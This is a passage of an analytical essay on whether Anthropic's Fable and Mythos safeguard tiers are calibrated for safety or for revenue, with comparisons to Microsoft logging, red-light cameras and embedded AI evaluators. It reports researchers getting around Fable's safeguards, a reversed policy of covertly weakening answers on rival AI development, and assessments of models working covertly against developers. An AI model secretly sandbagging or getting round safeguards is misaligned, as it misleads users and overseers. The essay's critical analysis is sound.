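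On 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at the same price, 60% below that of Mythos Preview. It said the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that this figure counts every fallback, including justified ones, so the share of sessions with a wrongful block must be lower.

But an average over all sessions can hide a serious problem for a few users. If biologists accounted for 4% of sessions, Anthropic could have blocked all of those sessions and still reported a figure under 5%. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes asking Fable "What is protein?" and getting a weaker model. Within days, the same question got a normal answer.

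Anthropic said it had blocked so much because it wanted to release Fable as soon as it safely could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". In August it added that waiting for a more precise biology filter would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. So money may have made the safeguards stricter in a way that the earlier model leaves out. Even if Anthropic earned nothing from blocked biology questions, blocking them crudely let it start selling Fable to programmers and banks sooner.

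Three days after the launch, the US government put both models under export controls, after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic says the method led Fable to point out some software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. The company then tested older and weaker models, including some from other companies, and found that they could do the same. Even so, it trained a stricter classifier, which stopped the method more than 99% of the time but flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government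 standoff* (Bove, 2026) called this "a fragile truce".

If Anthropic's account is right, the stricter classifier prevented little harm, because an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. None of the three views predicts such a tightening. Anthropic had a simpler reason for it. The company earned nothing from Fable while the model was suspended, and satisfying the government put it back on sale. But the account comes from Anthropic, whose product the government had stopped, and the government may have worried about what else the method could unlock.

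Some users complained that Fable was less intelligent after its return. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that an outside benchmark group found the model unchanged. The classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

### August to November

The August update, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, mainly helped people with everyday questions about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork. It also helped doctors and nurses. Fable still didn't handle virology, toxicology or molecular design, and Anthropic said it wasn't yet usable for professional drug development.

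A company that wanted to sell exemptions would have quickly offered one to drug companies, which have large research budgets and would probably pay well for the best model. Anthropic had promised a biology programme within weeks of the June launch, but by paddo's account it had only just enrolled the first participants at the start of September, all from American organisations.

On 21 August Anthropic let businesses on its Enterprise plan use Mythos 5 to scan their own code for security flaws. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that these customers receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but can't give Mythos instructions. This restriction makes the model much harder for them to misuse. Anthropic charged its standard rate per token, with no extra fee.

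In the same announcement, Anthropic promised $35 million in credits to groups that secure open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Credits cost Anthropic less than their face value, and some recipients may later become paying customers. But the credits went to defenders who could not have bought much access themselves.

Version 5.1 followed on 1 September. The base price stayed the same, but Anthropic now charged 75% less for text it had already processed, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic also said its cybersecurity safeguards now produced 60% fewer false positives, a figure that ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* repeated. Any user could now ask Fable to look for flaws in source code, though requests to build attacks still went to Opus 4.8.

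The scope did narrow, and there was a safety case for it. Anthropic's tests in June had already shown weaker models finding some of the same flaws, so blocking Fable from looking for them protected people less than it seemed to. Anthropic also said it had kept a wider safety margin for 5.1 because the model was better at hacking, and the classifiers still triggered more often than those on Opus 5.

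Anthropic cut the price of both Fable and Mythos by a fifth, to $8 and $40, with version 5.2 on 9 November. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that they ran up to 30% faster than the previous versions. By then, security teams could apply for Mythos through the Cyber Verification Program, which had earlier covered only weaker models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* invites life scientists to apply as well.

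Over the same months, Anthropic put classifiers on cheaper models, including Haiku 5.5. Those models had also become more capable, so the added danger could explain the change. A desire to sell upgrades explains it less well, because a customer blocked on a cheaper model can't avoid the safeguards by upgrading to Fable.

### What false positives cost Fable's users

When Anthropic launched version 5.1, it published scores for both Fable and Mythos on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks in fields such as physics simulation, computer-aided design and mathematical proof. Since the two are the same model, the difference shows what the safeguards cost. The scores quoted by paddo were:

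| Model | Score | Points behind Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 60.9% | 0 |
| Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | 5.1 |
| Opus 5 | 52.3% | 8.6 |
| Fable 5 | 42.0% | 18.9 |

Anthropic attributed the gap of 5.1 points to tasks on which its cybersecurity safeguards had intervened. None of the tasks was about cybersecurity, according to paddo, so these were false positives. Mythos 5.1 scored 8.6 points higher than Opus 5, but Fable 5.1 scored only 3.5 points higher. Someone who chose Fable over Opus therefore got about 40% of the underlying model's improvement on this test.

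The gap is about three tasks out of 66, and each score has a standard error of about two points, so some of it could be chance. Anthropic also ran the test with older, less precise safeguards than those it released, so customers probably lost less. In November it used a different benchmark, Terminal-Bench-Science, for which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos, a loss of only 0.7 points.

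An average benchmark score also can't show how differently the classifiers affect users. A programmer who never triggers one loses nothing, while someone who designs medicines gets the weaker model for much of their work.

### The limit on building rival models

When users asked Fable 5 for help developing the most advanced language models, one of its original safeguards called for Anthropic to make the answers less effective without telling them. Anthropic planned to do this by altering the user's prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings. It disclosed the policy in Fable's system card, a document of more than 300 pages on the model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic expected the policy to affect about 0.03% of traffic, Fortune (2026) reported.

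Anthropic's reason was that Fable could speed up other AI developers, who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. It also noted that using Claude to develop competing models already broke its terms of service.

Researchers were furious. Nathan Lambert, who studies how to train language models, called a model that secretly becomes less intelligent "categorically misaligned". A researcher whose experiment failed could not have told whether the idea was bad or Fable had given poor help.

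Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the launch. It apologised, said it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and promised to send flagged requests openly to Opus 4.8. It then rewrote the system card to match. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the openness but wanted the company to drop this category of refusals.

The change made the limit visible but did not remove it. The limit still applies to Fable 5.2, where it covers a narrow set of tasks, such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train a model across many computers.

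Of the evidence in the record, the restriction on help with AI development best fits the commercial view of scope. A rival who builds a better model directly threatens Anthropic's income. Anthropic uses its own models in its AI research, which also speeds up AI development, and it advertises Fable 5.2 for improving machine-learning systems. Its verification programmes cover cybersecurity and the life sciences but not AI development, so a rival can't get an exemption by proving that it is careful. In its developer guide, Anthropic describes the blocked category as help with "competing AI models", restricted under its commercial terms.

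A second Fortune (2026) report quotes Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, suggesting the opposite rule. The company with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else could. That would slow the leader instead of its followers. Anthropic could answer that the leader's safeguards matter more than its speed, and that holding back a careful company would let a careless one take the lead. This answer assumes that Anthropic is the careful company, which Anthropic isn't well placed to judge.

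### Ben Thompson's argument

Ben Thompson made the best-known case that Anthropic's safety policies serve its interests. He published it as *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* in Stratechery, his newsletter on the technology business, in June, while both models were suspended.

Thompson writes that companies like Anthropic spend billions of dollars on a new model, and competitors then train cheaper models on its answers. If customers come to see models as interchangeable, developers won't recover their costs. To avoid this, Thompson argues, an AI company has to deal directly with users and replace the software they work in. It also needs usage data to improve its models.

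Thompson then argues that the policies announced with Fable served these ends. In his account, the 30-day retention rule gave Anthropic customers' data, which it promised not to train on, and the limit on frontier development held back rivals. He also predicts that Anthropic will increasingly offer its best abilities through products designed for particular kinds of work, restrict direct access to the models, and cite safety as the reason.

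Thompson thinks Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe that they understand the dangers better than others do, and he calls the match between that belief and their business interests "the most beautiful coincidence in the world". Their sincerity worries him, because people who are sure of their own good intentions can justify almost anything.

The best reply is that several of the policies were bad for business, so looking only at the profitable ones exaggerates how often safety and profit coincide. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public for two months. It denied drug designers access to its best model, and at first it lost money each time it blocked a request. The retention rule annoyed so many customers that Anthropic redesigned it within three months.

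That reply is good, but Anthropic's shortage of computing power in June weakens it. The company planned to remove Fable from its standard subscriptions after two weeks, until it had more capacity. A company that can't serve everyone loses less by turning some customers away. Anthropic may also have benefited from the publicity about a model too dangerous to release.

Thompson's prediction has come partly true. As he expected, the August scans gave customers Mythos's findings without access to the model. But Anthropic also began working with security companies to build Mythos into their products, so those companies keep the customer relationship, and by November it had given more people direct access to the model.

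Even if Thompson is right about motives, that is only a reason to check the safeguards more carefully, especially where they restrict Anthropic's competitors.

### How the predictions did

The pricing evidence goes against the commercial view. Fable and Mythos have cost the same since June, so Anthropic's tiers still fail the price-fence test. For customers who already had the unrestricted version, the price fell by 68% in seven months. A company selling exemptions would be unlikely to cut its price that much. Anthropic might still profit from vetted customers in other ways, such as larger contracts, but its published prices don't show this.

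The evidence is mixed on whether safety or income better explains what Anthropic blocks. Danger explains the blocks on hacking and biology well, since they followed abilities that could do great damage, and they cost Anthropic sales to wealthy customers. The limit on frontier AI work also has a safety argument, but it blocks the use that most threatens Anthropic's income and offers no way to qualify for an exemption. Anthropic later began charging for some refusals, which gives it a small new reason to block too much, though there is no sign yet that it has done so.

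Neither company's exemptions look much like a reward for spending. They went first to defenders of important software, including some very large companies that are valuable customers but also protect a great many people. Limiting scans to Enterprise customers looks more like such a reward, since a small business without that plan couldn't buy them. But Anthropic had already been offering the scanning tool only to those customers, and the credits for open-source groups suggest that access didn't depend only on spending.

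Anthropic loosened its safeguards much faster than the commercial view predicts. It greatly reduced biology blocks within two months and cybersecurity blocks within three. By comparison, Zyrtec stayed prescription-only for more than six years after advisers called it safe enough to sell over the counter.

It's harder to tell whether better detection or competition caused the loosening, since either would reduce false positives. Anthropic did rewrite and retrain its biology classifier, and it unblocked everyday health questions before drug design, as you would expect if it started with the less dangerous topic. But far more people ask everyday health questions, and they could easily switch to another chatbot. The price cuts suggest that competition was strong, although cheaper computing may explain some of them.

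### Pressure to loosen, and who counts the errors

Income from blocking gives a company an incentive to make its threshold stricter, while competition for customers gives it an incentive to loosen it. So far the incentive to be strict looks weak in these tiers, apart from the limit on rivals. Anthropic earned less from a blocked request than from an answered one until around September, and customers couldn't simply pay to avoid being blocked. The incentive to loosen is much stronger, because every wrongful block gives a customer a reason to try a competitor.

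Customers notice false positives at once and complain. A false negative helps an attacker, who has no reason to report it, and the victim may never learn that an AI model was involved. A company that loosened its safeguards too far could therefore go a long time without hearing complaints from its users.

The published figures have the same bias, and most come from the companies that sell the tiers. Anthropic supplied the figures of 5% of sessions, 85% fewer biology fallbacks and 60% fewer cybersecurity false positives, none of which measures how many harmful requests get through. For the August update, Anthropic said it had checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no rate.

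In June Anthropic reported that government researchers had tested Fable's old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong, and an outside firm hired to test the launch version couldn't get it to answer a single directly harmful cybersecurity request. Those tests came before the large reductions in August and September. Running the same harmful requests against the classifiers from before and after each update would show whether Anthropic had built a better filter or just a more lenient one.

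## What keeps a profitable safeguard calibrated

Revenue can make a safeguard too strict or too lenient, extend it to harmless uses, or keep it in force after the danger has passed. Governments and customers have tried several remedies, and each deals with only some of these faults.

### Removing the revenue

The simplest remedy is to stop the safeguard from earning money. A seller can charge the same for its restricted and unrestricted versions, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos, or include basic protection in everything it sells. Either way, the seller has less reason to serve ordinary customers badly so that they pay for something better.

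Microsoft did the second after a break-in. Organisations that keep their email on Microsoft's servers can search logs of who signed in and what they did. Until 2023, one of the most useful logs, which shows when someone opens a message, came only with Microsoft's more expensive licences. The top business licence cost $57 per user per month, compared with $36 for the one below it. An office of 1,000 people would have paid an extra $252,000 a year for the top licence, which also included many other features.

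In May 2023 hackers linked to China began reading email with a stolen Microsoft signing key, which let them forge proof that they had logged in. They reached the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, and took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. In June an alert written by the department's security staff detected unusual access, and the department told Microsoft, which hadn't noticed. The alert searched logs that the department had paid extra for, so a victim with a cheaper licence couldn't have run the same search.

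In July Microsoft agreed to give standard customers the email log and more than 30 other kinds of record at no extra charge, and to keep their logs for 180 days instead of 90. The change did not reach every federal agency that used the service until February 2024.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts, investigated the intrusion for the US government and published its findings in April 2024. It concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and had an inadequate security culture. The board blamed the break-in on errors that included Microsoft's handling of old keys. Microsoft had stopped replacing them in 2021, after a replacement caused an outage, and still couldn't explain how the hackers had obtained one. Charging for logs didn't cause the break-in, but it limited which victims could detect it. The board recommended that all cloud companies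 provide basic logs for free.

The change had drawbacks. Microsoft has to pay to store the extra records, which it could easily afford because its security business was bringing in more than $20 billion a year. A smaller provider might cover the expense by raising its basic price, so customers who never read the logs would pay for them too. Customers also still need trained staff to read the logs. And Microsoft kept charging extra for longer storage, so a standard customer that discovers a break-in after seven months may find the earliest records gone.

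Removing the revenue from a safeguard can also remove the reason to offer both a restricted and an unrestricted version. Suppose an AI company spends $600 to vet each customer for its unrestricted model, which it sells at the ordinary price. A bank spends $10,000 a month on the restricted model and would spend $11,000 on the unrestricted one, so the company would recover the vetting cost in under three weeks. A lone security researcher's spending would rise from $50 a month to $55, so recovering the cost would take ten years.

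A company that considered only profit would vet the bank and turn the researcher away. If vetting cost much more, or one bad customer could bring a ruinous lawsuit, it might offer everyone only the restricted version. Letting the company charge what the vetting costs, and no more, would avoid much of this, though the researcher would still have to pay $600.

### Separating the people who decide from the people who gain

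Another remedy leaves the revenue in place but takes the decision away from whoever earns it. The CREATES Act did this by letting the FDA decide whether a generic company's safety plan was good enough. Cities have had more trouble doing this with red-light cameras.

A private company usually installs and runs the cameras. In San Diego that company, Lockheed Martin, received $70 from each $271 fine. In 2001 a judge threw out the camera evidence against about 300 drivers, partly because the company had a financial stake in how many drivers it caught. From 2004 California banned new contracts that paid camera companies per ticket or a share of the fines.

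Some cities then agreed to a flat monthly fee but added a clause that they would never owe more than the cameras collected. Suppose the fee is $5,000 and each ticket brings the city $100. The vendor loses $100 for every ticket short of 50 and earns nothing extra for tickets beyond that. Under this clause, the vendor still had an incentive to issue more tickets at crossings that produced few of them, where cameras were least needed.

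The length of the yellow light also affects how many tickets a camera produces. For a level road, engineers commonly calculate it as

*y* = *t* + *v* / (2*a*)

where *t* is the driver's reaction time, about 1 second, *v* is the car's speed and *a* is a comfortable rate of braking, about 10 feet per second every second. At 45 miles an hour a car covers 66 feet a second, and the formula gives 4.3 seconds. A driver at that speed needs about 284 feet to stop. Anyone closer has to keep going, and 4.3 seconds is how long it takes to cover 284 feet. If a city sets the light to 3.3 seconds, a driver between 218 and 284 feet away can neither stop comfortably nor reach the line before the red. The camera then catches people who did nothing careless.

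Richard Retting and colleagues reported in 2008 that, in Philadelphia, adding about a second to the yellow light cut red-light running by 36%. Cameras then cut the remaining violations by 96%. Only the cameras bring in fines. According to the U.S. PIRG Education Fund's *Caution: Red Light Cameras Ahead* (2011), some contracts could penalise a city for lengthening its yellow lights.

Chicago's minimum yellow light was three seconds, and the city didn't issue red-light camera tickets when the recorded time was shorter. In 2014, while changing vendors, it began accepting 2.9 seconds. Its inspector general counted about 77,000 extra tickets, worth $7.7 million, though drivers had become no more dangerous. The city then went back to the old cutoff. Rules about contracts do little to prevent bribery, and Chicago's earlier vendor, Redflex, had bribed the official who managed the programme. A court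 sentenced him to ten years in prison.

The evidence on whether red-light cameras improve safety is mixed. A 2005 federal study of 132 intersections found about 25% fewer side-on collisions but 15% more rear-end ones, as more drivers braked hard at the lights. It still found a modest net benefit, because side-on crashes are usually worse. Houston removed its cameras after a 2010 referendum. Justin Gallagher and Paul Fisher found that side-on crashes then rose and other crashes fell, with no clear change in the total or in injuries.

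Changing the vendor's contract doesn't remove the city's own financial incentive. In 2008 Dallas switched off more than a quarter of its cameras because drivers had grown more careful and the fines no longer covered the cost. That may have been sensible, but the city based its decision on income.

From 2000, Britain let local partnerships recover the cost of speed cameras from the fines, while the Treasury kept the rest. Most new cameras had to go where people had already been killed or badly hurt. After 2007, councils paid for cameras out of a general road-safety grant instead. When the government cut that grant in 2010, Oxfordshire turned its cameras off for eight months. Officials who gain nothing from a safeguard may not fight for its budget, which is the main objection to separating its funding from the revenue it raises.

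### Making mistakes visible

Published error rates can show that a company has made a threshold stricter or looser for profit, but a lot depends on which rate it publishes. The strict filter from the lie-detector example blocks 16% of harmless requests, but 95% of the requests it blocks are harmless. A company could publish the 16% to look precise, or the 95% as an excuse to loosen the filter.

In January 2025 Meta estimated that one or two in ten of its post removals might be mistakes, and gave this as a reason for loosening its rules. The estimate doesn't include the harm that the correct removals prevented, though Meta may still have been right to loosen the rules.

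Measuring a safeguard's false negatives requires someone to attack it on purpose. In 2015 undercover government testers got fake weapons or explosives past TSA screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, according to results leaked to ABC News. The TSA retrained its staff, but when testers returned in 2017 the failure rate was reportedly still around 80%, down from 96%. The agency keeps such results secret where it can, because attackers could use them to judge their chances of success.

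People who are told that a safeguard has blocked them, and who can appeal, can use what they know to point out false positives. The private insurers in America's Medicare Advantage programme, which cover older people with public money, require approval before some treatments. This is meant to prevent unnecessary or unsafe care, but insurers also keep what they don't spend. The health department's inspector general found that between 2014 and 2016 insurers reversed 75% of the refusals that people appealed. But patients and doctors appealed only 1% of all refusals.

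People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 75% isn't the insurers' overall error rate. When the inspector general later checked a sample of refused requests for approval, 13% met Medicare's rules. Because almost nobody appeals, most of those mistakes stand and the insurer keeps the money.

Another objection for AI models is that an attacker can use a notice explaining a refusal to work out what to rephrase. Appeals also do nothing about false negatives.

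### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

Restrictions often outlast the danger because somebody has to act to end them. An expiry date makes them lapse unless somebody renews them. In theory, this also weakens the trap Tullock described, unless investors expect routine renewal and ignore the date.

The best-documented American example of a safety measure with an expiry date has little to do with profit. After the September 2001 attacks, the Patriot Act gave the government new surveillance powers, and 16 of its provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and kept renewing the other two. The government used one of those two to collect Americans' phone records in bulk until Congress ended the practice in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed it. Each expiry date gave opponents a chance to bargain, but they failed at several before the leak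 gave them evidence.

Occupational licensing is closer to the case of the North Carolina dentists. From 1976, many American states set expiry dates for their licensing boards so that legislators would have to consider whether each was still needed. In *The De-licensing of Occupations in the United States* (2015), Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons found only eight cases in about 40 years where a state stopped licensing an occupation. Licence holders turned up to defend their boards, and few customers came to oppose them.

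A scheduled review is milder, because the rule continues unless the reviewer changes it. The makers of drugs with an FDA safety programme, such as Revlimid, normally have to report after 18 months, three years and seven years on how well the programme works. In 2013 the health department's inspector general examined the reports for 49 programmes. The FDA had judged that only seven were meeting all their goals, and nearly half of the reports left out information the FDA had requested. A review is worth much less when the company that profits from the safeguard supplies the evidence.

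The FDA can end a drug safety programme when there is good enough evidence that it is no longer needed. Clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia, can destroy white blood cells, and for years pharmacies couldn't supply it without a recorded blood test. In 2024 FDA advisers voted 14 to 1 that this programme was no longer necessary, and the agency ended it the next year. Cheap generic copies of clozapine had been on sale for decades, so no company had much to lose from the change.

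Expiry dates can also end a rule that hardly anyone wants to end. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend the rules that protect dangerous chemicals from terrorists. One senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and the rules lapsed. An automatic review with a published reason for keeping or changing the rule carries less of this risk, but it is easier to treat as a formality.

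### Letting outsiders in

All these remedies depend on facts the company holds. In October 2026 Anthropic provided six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, with office space, company equipment and much the same access to internal tools as its own risk teams have, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals and some is commercially sensitive, so outsiders will examine it and report what they conclude.

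Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in agreed categories and decides what falls into them. This is still an improvement on the terms for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), under which Anthropic could have blocked the whole review, although it redacted nothing.

METR used its new access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other AI developers. METR could still tell readers about the redactions.

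METR also disagreed publicly with Anthropic about a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. That threshold concerns how far AI has automated research, not how readily a classifier blocks a customer.

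OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering four organisations, which it set out in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards "during training and internal use" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). The table compares the announced assessment subjects with the safeguards that customers encounter.

| Assessor | Announced subject | Bearing on customers' safeguards |
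|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Safety commitments, incidents, alignment and training | Could check a commitment about classifiers or access, if Anthropic made one |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Testing models, their alignment and their safeguards | Could include classifiers |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Outside the subject |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run, and the monitoring of models | Outside the subject |
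| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's alignment tests work | Outside the subject |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | Outside the subject |

Accenture's work comes closest to examining classifier thresholds. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic also expects embedded evaluators to follow the decisions that govern how it builds and deploys its models, which could include who gets an exemption. But testing whether a safeguard stops attackers is different from checking whether it blocks too many honest people or whether income influenced its threshold.

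Revenue isn't among the announced subjects at either company, and an assessor who came across sales figures might not be free to publish them. The sample contract terms in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which predate the embedded pilots, treated information about OpenAI's business, finances and customers as confidential. An outsider would need that information to find out whether a restriction earns money.

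GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends beginning with the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, their security permissions and the alignment of models. That order is reasonable, because the risk that a model might escape its developer's control is more urgent than a toxicologist's wrongly blocked question. For now, though, customers mostly have to take the company's word for how well its classifiers are set.

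OpenAI's assessors also have less access than METR has at Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's assessment pilot much more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work in which OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and OpenAI's board safety committee will receive the unredacted findings.

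Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, with six people for four months and a similar right to explain its limits. But EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that outside researchers think those limits may keep Apollo from reaching a definite answer.

The main objection is that these examiners have no power. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, close social ties to the people it examines, and only such authority as Anthropic can revoke. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examiners, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that the work may have little effect if companies ignore the findings when they make decisions.

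An examiner who depends on a company's fees also has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Anthropic is paying Accenture, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce has declined payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

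Another difficulty, which Cotra (2026) raises in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that AI companies make few standard safety claims that an auditor could prove right or wrong. This is a serious obstacle to auditing claims about loss of control, where nobody has settled what to measure, but a smaller one for classifiers, because an outsider with access could check a company's stated error rates after every update.

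Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including who should pay them.
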